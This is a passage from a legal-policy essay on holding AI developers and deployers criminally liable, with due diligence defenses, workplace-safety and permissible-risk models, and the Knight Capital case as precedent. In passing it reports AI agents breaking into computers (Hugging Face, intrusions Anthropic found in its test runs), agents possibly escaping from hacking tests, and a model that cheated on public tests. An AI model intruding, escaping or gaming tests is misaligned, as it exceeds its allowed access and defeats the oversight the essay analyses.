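Darryl Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), written after the break-in at Hugging Face, adapts section 199 to AI. Slabe is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia. Under the proposal, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Using a system internally would count as deploying it. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

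Liability with a due diligence defense would not require anyone to find a state of mind in the software. Slabe prefers this approach to Diamantis's idea of treating software as an employee, partly because a company's guilt would depend on the quality of its safeguards, which would be examined at a public trial, with evidence.

Basing the crime on harm has drawbacks, though. Fraud is wrong no matter how much the victim loses, but many large harms are lawful. An AI system that helps one retailer undercut another may bankrupt the competitor without breaking any rule. The statute would have to list the kinds of harm that count, and writing that list would bring back much of the difficulty Slabe hopes to avoid. A harm threshold would also exclude near misses. Slabe says the damage from the summer's break-ins was contained, so a high threshold might have excluded the incidents that prompted the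 proposal.

The offense would not cover most violations by deployers. For example, a robot that crosses an empty street on red harms nobody, and the restaurant chain that rents the robot did not develop it. A clinic that buys an AI agent did not develop its system either.

Slabe considered leaving out the defense but kept it. American courts have mostly confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offenses with modest penalties, and Slabe's offense could lead a court to order a model withdrawn or put a company on probation. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would also weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express. These are good reasons to allow the defense for a crime this serious, and they match the last two *Holdridge* factors, but they have little bearing on an offense punished by a small fine.

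Slabe's argument about innovation is weaker. Slabe writes that strict liability usually applies to activities with a narrow benefit, such as transporting nuclear waste, so deterring some of the activity does society little harm, whereas AI has far more uses. This fairly describes the abnormally dangerous activities in tort law. But public welfare offenses have covered selling food, selling medicine and driving for generations, and few activities are more widely useful.

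Slabe does accept strict liability for a company that misses a reporting deadline or releases a system without a required audit. In both cases compliance depends on what people at the company do, not on how the model behaves. The audit rule is straightforward because a company knows at launch whether it has had an audit.

A reporting deadline is trickier because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. After the news about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and disclosed three intrusions it had missed. If a strict deadline had run from the date of each intrusion, Anthropic could have been liable three times for reporting late, which would have given it a reason not to look. The deadline should therefore start when the company discovers the incident. The law would also need a separate duty to look for incidents, and that duty probably has to depend on reasonable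 care.

### Workplace safety and permissible risk

The Singapore Academy of Law's 2021 report on criminal liability, robotics and AI systems discusses another model, workplace safety law. These laws name the organizations responsible for a hazard and require them to do whatever is reasonably practicable to prevent harm. In Britain, an employer that says it could not practicably have done more has to prove it.

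Unlike Slabe's model, this one would let the state act before any harm occurs. A factory owner who leaves a saw unguarded has broken the law even if no one is hurt. Similarly, a regulator could act against a company that ran hacking tests on a machine connected to the internet, even if no agent had escaped. The state would have to prove that the precautions were missing.

Athina Sachoulidou (2024) analyzes the problem using permissible risk, a doctrine in continental European criminal law. Society tolerates some dangers, such as those of ordinary driving, because the activity is useful. A person who stays within the tolerated limits commits no crime, even if someone gets hurt. Under a due diligence defense, by contrast, the defendant has committed the prohibited act and must show due diligence to be excused.

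The doctrine of permissible risk depends on someone setting the limits, and for most uses of AI nobody has done so in any detail. The result also depends on which act a court considers. Launching a fleet that will occasionally run a red light may be a permissible risk, since a city that licenses robotaxis knows they will make mistakes, but running the light is not permissible because the traffic code forbids it. The doctrine is therefore more useful for deciding whether a company committed a serious crime when one of its cars killed someone than for deciding who pays a traffic fine.

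### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

American securities law already punishes firms for failing to control their software. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital received 212 customer orders. While trying to fill them, its automated system sent about four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). A coding defect stopped the system from recognizing when it had filled an order. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* describes the defect as already known. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt.

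In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, in the agency's first action under its market access rule (SEC 2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the rule requires brokers to "establish, document and maintain" controls that are reasonably designed to manage the risks of trading. The agency alleged that Knight's controls fell short of this standard; sending mistaken orders was not in itself the violation. Knight neither admitted nor denied the allegation, and it agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

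The regulator had the burden of proof in this case and still reached a settlement within 15 months. The duty to document controls probably helped, because a regulator can read what a firm has written down, and a firm with no documents has already broken the rule. Requiring licensed deployers to keep records could therefore have much the same effect as shifting the burden of proof to them.

The case is less informative about deterrence. Knight's trading losses were about 38 times its penalty, so Knight already had a strong reason to prevent the error. A deployer whose agent breaks into a stranger's computers may lose nothing itself, so the penalty would matter far more.

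### What a deployer would have to prove

No court has yet worked out what all reasonable care means for an AI deployer. Dickson's "proper system" test and the Knight case suggest what it might ask about:

| Precaution | Evidence that would help | Evidence that would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The deployer compared independent test results | It chose a model that often cheated in public tests because it was cheap |
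| Testing | Trials on its own routes or files, including in bad conditions | It relied on the seller's demonstration |
| Monitoring | A named employee reviews logs and complaints every week | Nobody opened the logs |
| Staged release | A few robots first, and more once the violation rate was known | An overnight update to the whole fleet, with no way to reverse it |
| Speed of repair | The deployer closed a route on the day it found a fault | Hundreds of tickets at the same address |

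Courts will find the last row the easiest to judge, because anyone can compare the date of a complaint with the date of a repair. Waymo would have had trouble proving diligence over its 577 parking tickets at 85 North Point Street, even if its software worked well elsewhere.

The standard should also depend on what the deployer can do. A clinic can restrict and check its AI agent but cannot retrain the model. Dickson wrote that the defendant has to prove only its own diligence, so a careful clinic should not be held liable because its supplier was careless.

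### What the defense does to incentives

In the earlier example of the restaurant chain, with a $200 fine and absolute liability, software costing $100,000 a year would cut the chain's expected fines from $200,000 to $40,000. With a due diligence defense, if a court accepted that using the software amounted to taking all reasonable care, the chain would pay no fines once it had the software, saving the full $200,000.

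The defense can therefore make up for a fine that is slightly too low. If the fine is $120, the chain buys the software only when the defense is available, because the software then saves it $120,000 in fines, compared with $96,000 under absolute liability.

But once the chain has met the standard, it has no reason to do better. As under a negligence rule, it pays nothing for the remaining harm, and it will keep its dangerous route across the wide road unless a court finds the route itself careless.

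The defense could also give companies a reason to keep looking for their own violations. If reasonable care includes reading the robots' logs, a chain that reads them and promptly fixes what it finds should not owe fines for the crossings it uncovered. But if it reads them and does nothing, what it found will be evidence against it.

### Trials, paperwork and missing evidence

All this assumes that proving diligence is free. After buying the software, the chain in the example would receive about 200 tickets a year, totaling $40,000. If lawyers and expert witnesses cost more than that, the chain will pay the tickets, and the defense will make no difference. Cases about AI agents could be much more expensive. Slabe cites METR on the complexity and cost of investigating patterns in agents' behavior. The offense he proposes would spare prosecutors that inquiry into the software's state of mind,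 but a trial of a company's safeguards would still be slow.

For small fines, a legislature could leave out the defense and cap the total fines for each software fault. If it allows the defense, a court or regulator could hold one hearing per fault instead of one per violation. When a faulty update makes a fleet run 1,000 red lights, the evidence of the deployer's care is the same for every violation.

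Companies may also learn to document diligence without practicing it. Something like this happened at Knight. According to Compliance Week, its review mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, and paid too little attention to what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. British authorities have tried to prevent such paper compliance with the fraud offense. Government guidance sets out six principles, including risk assessment and monitoring, but Solicitors Journal's *Failure to prevent fraud* reports that following them strictly gives no "safe harbour". The Serious Fraud Office also warns that having policies and controls does not automatically make a compliance program effective, according to the law firm CMS.

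With AI fleets, courts can use logs to check whether a precaution worked, for example by comparing how often a robotaxi ran red lights before and after an update. They can seldom do this with fraud, because nobody knows how many frauds a training course prevented. A judge should give this data more weight than any compliance manual. Similar data will be harder to get for an AI agent that does paperwork, so courts will find it harder to spot compliance measures that have no effect.

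Reversing the burden of proof helps when the company has all the evidence, because a company that produces nothing loses. But a company can still produce only the records that help its case, and a prosecutor without engineers may not know what is missing. Besides penalizing false disclosure, the law should therefore make deployers of risky systems keep complete logs for a fixed period and let the regulator's own experts read them. The developer may hold the records a small deployer needs for its defense, so a clinic facing a fine, for example, should be able to make its supplier hand over the agent's logs.
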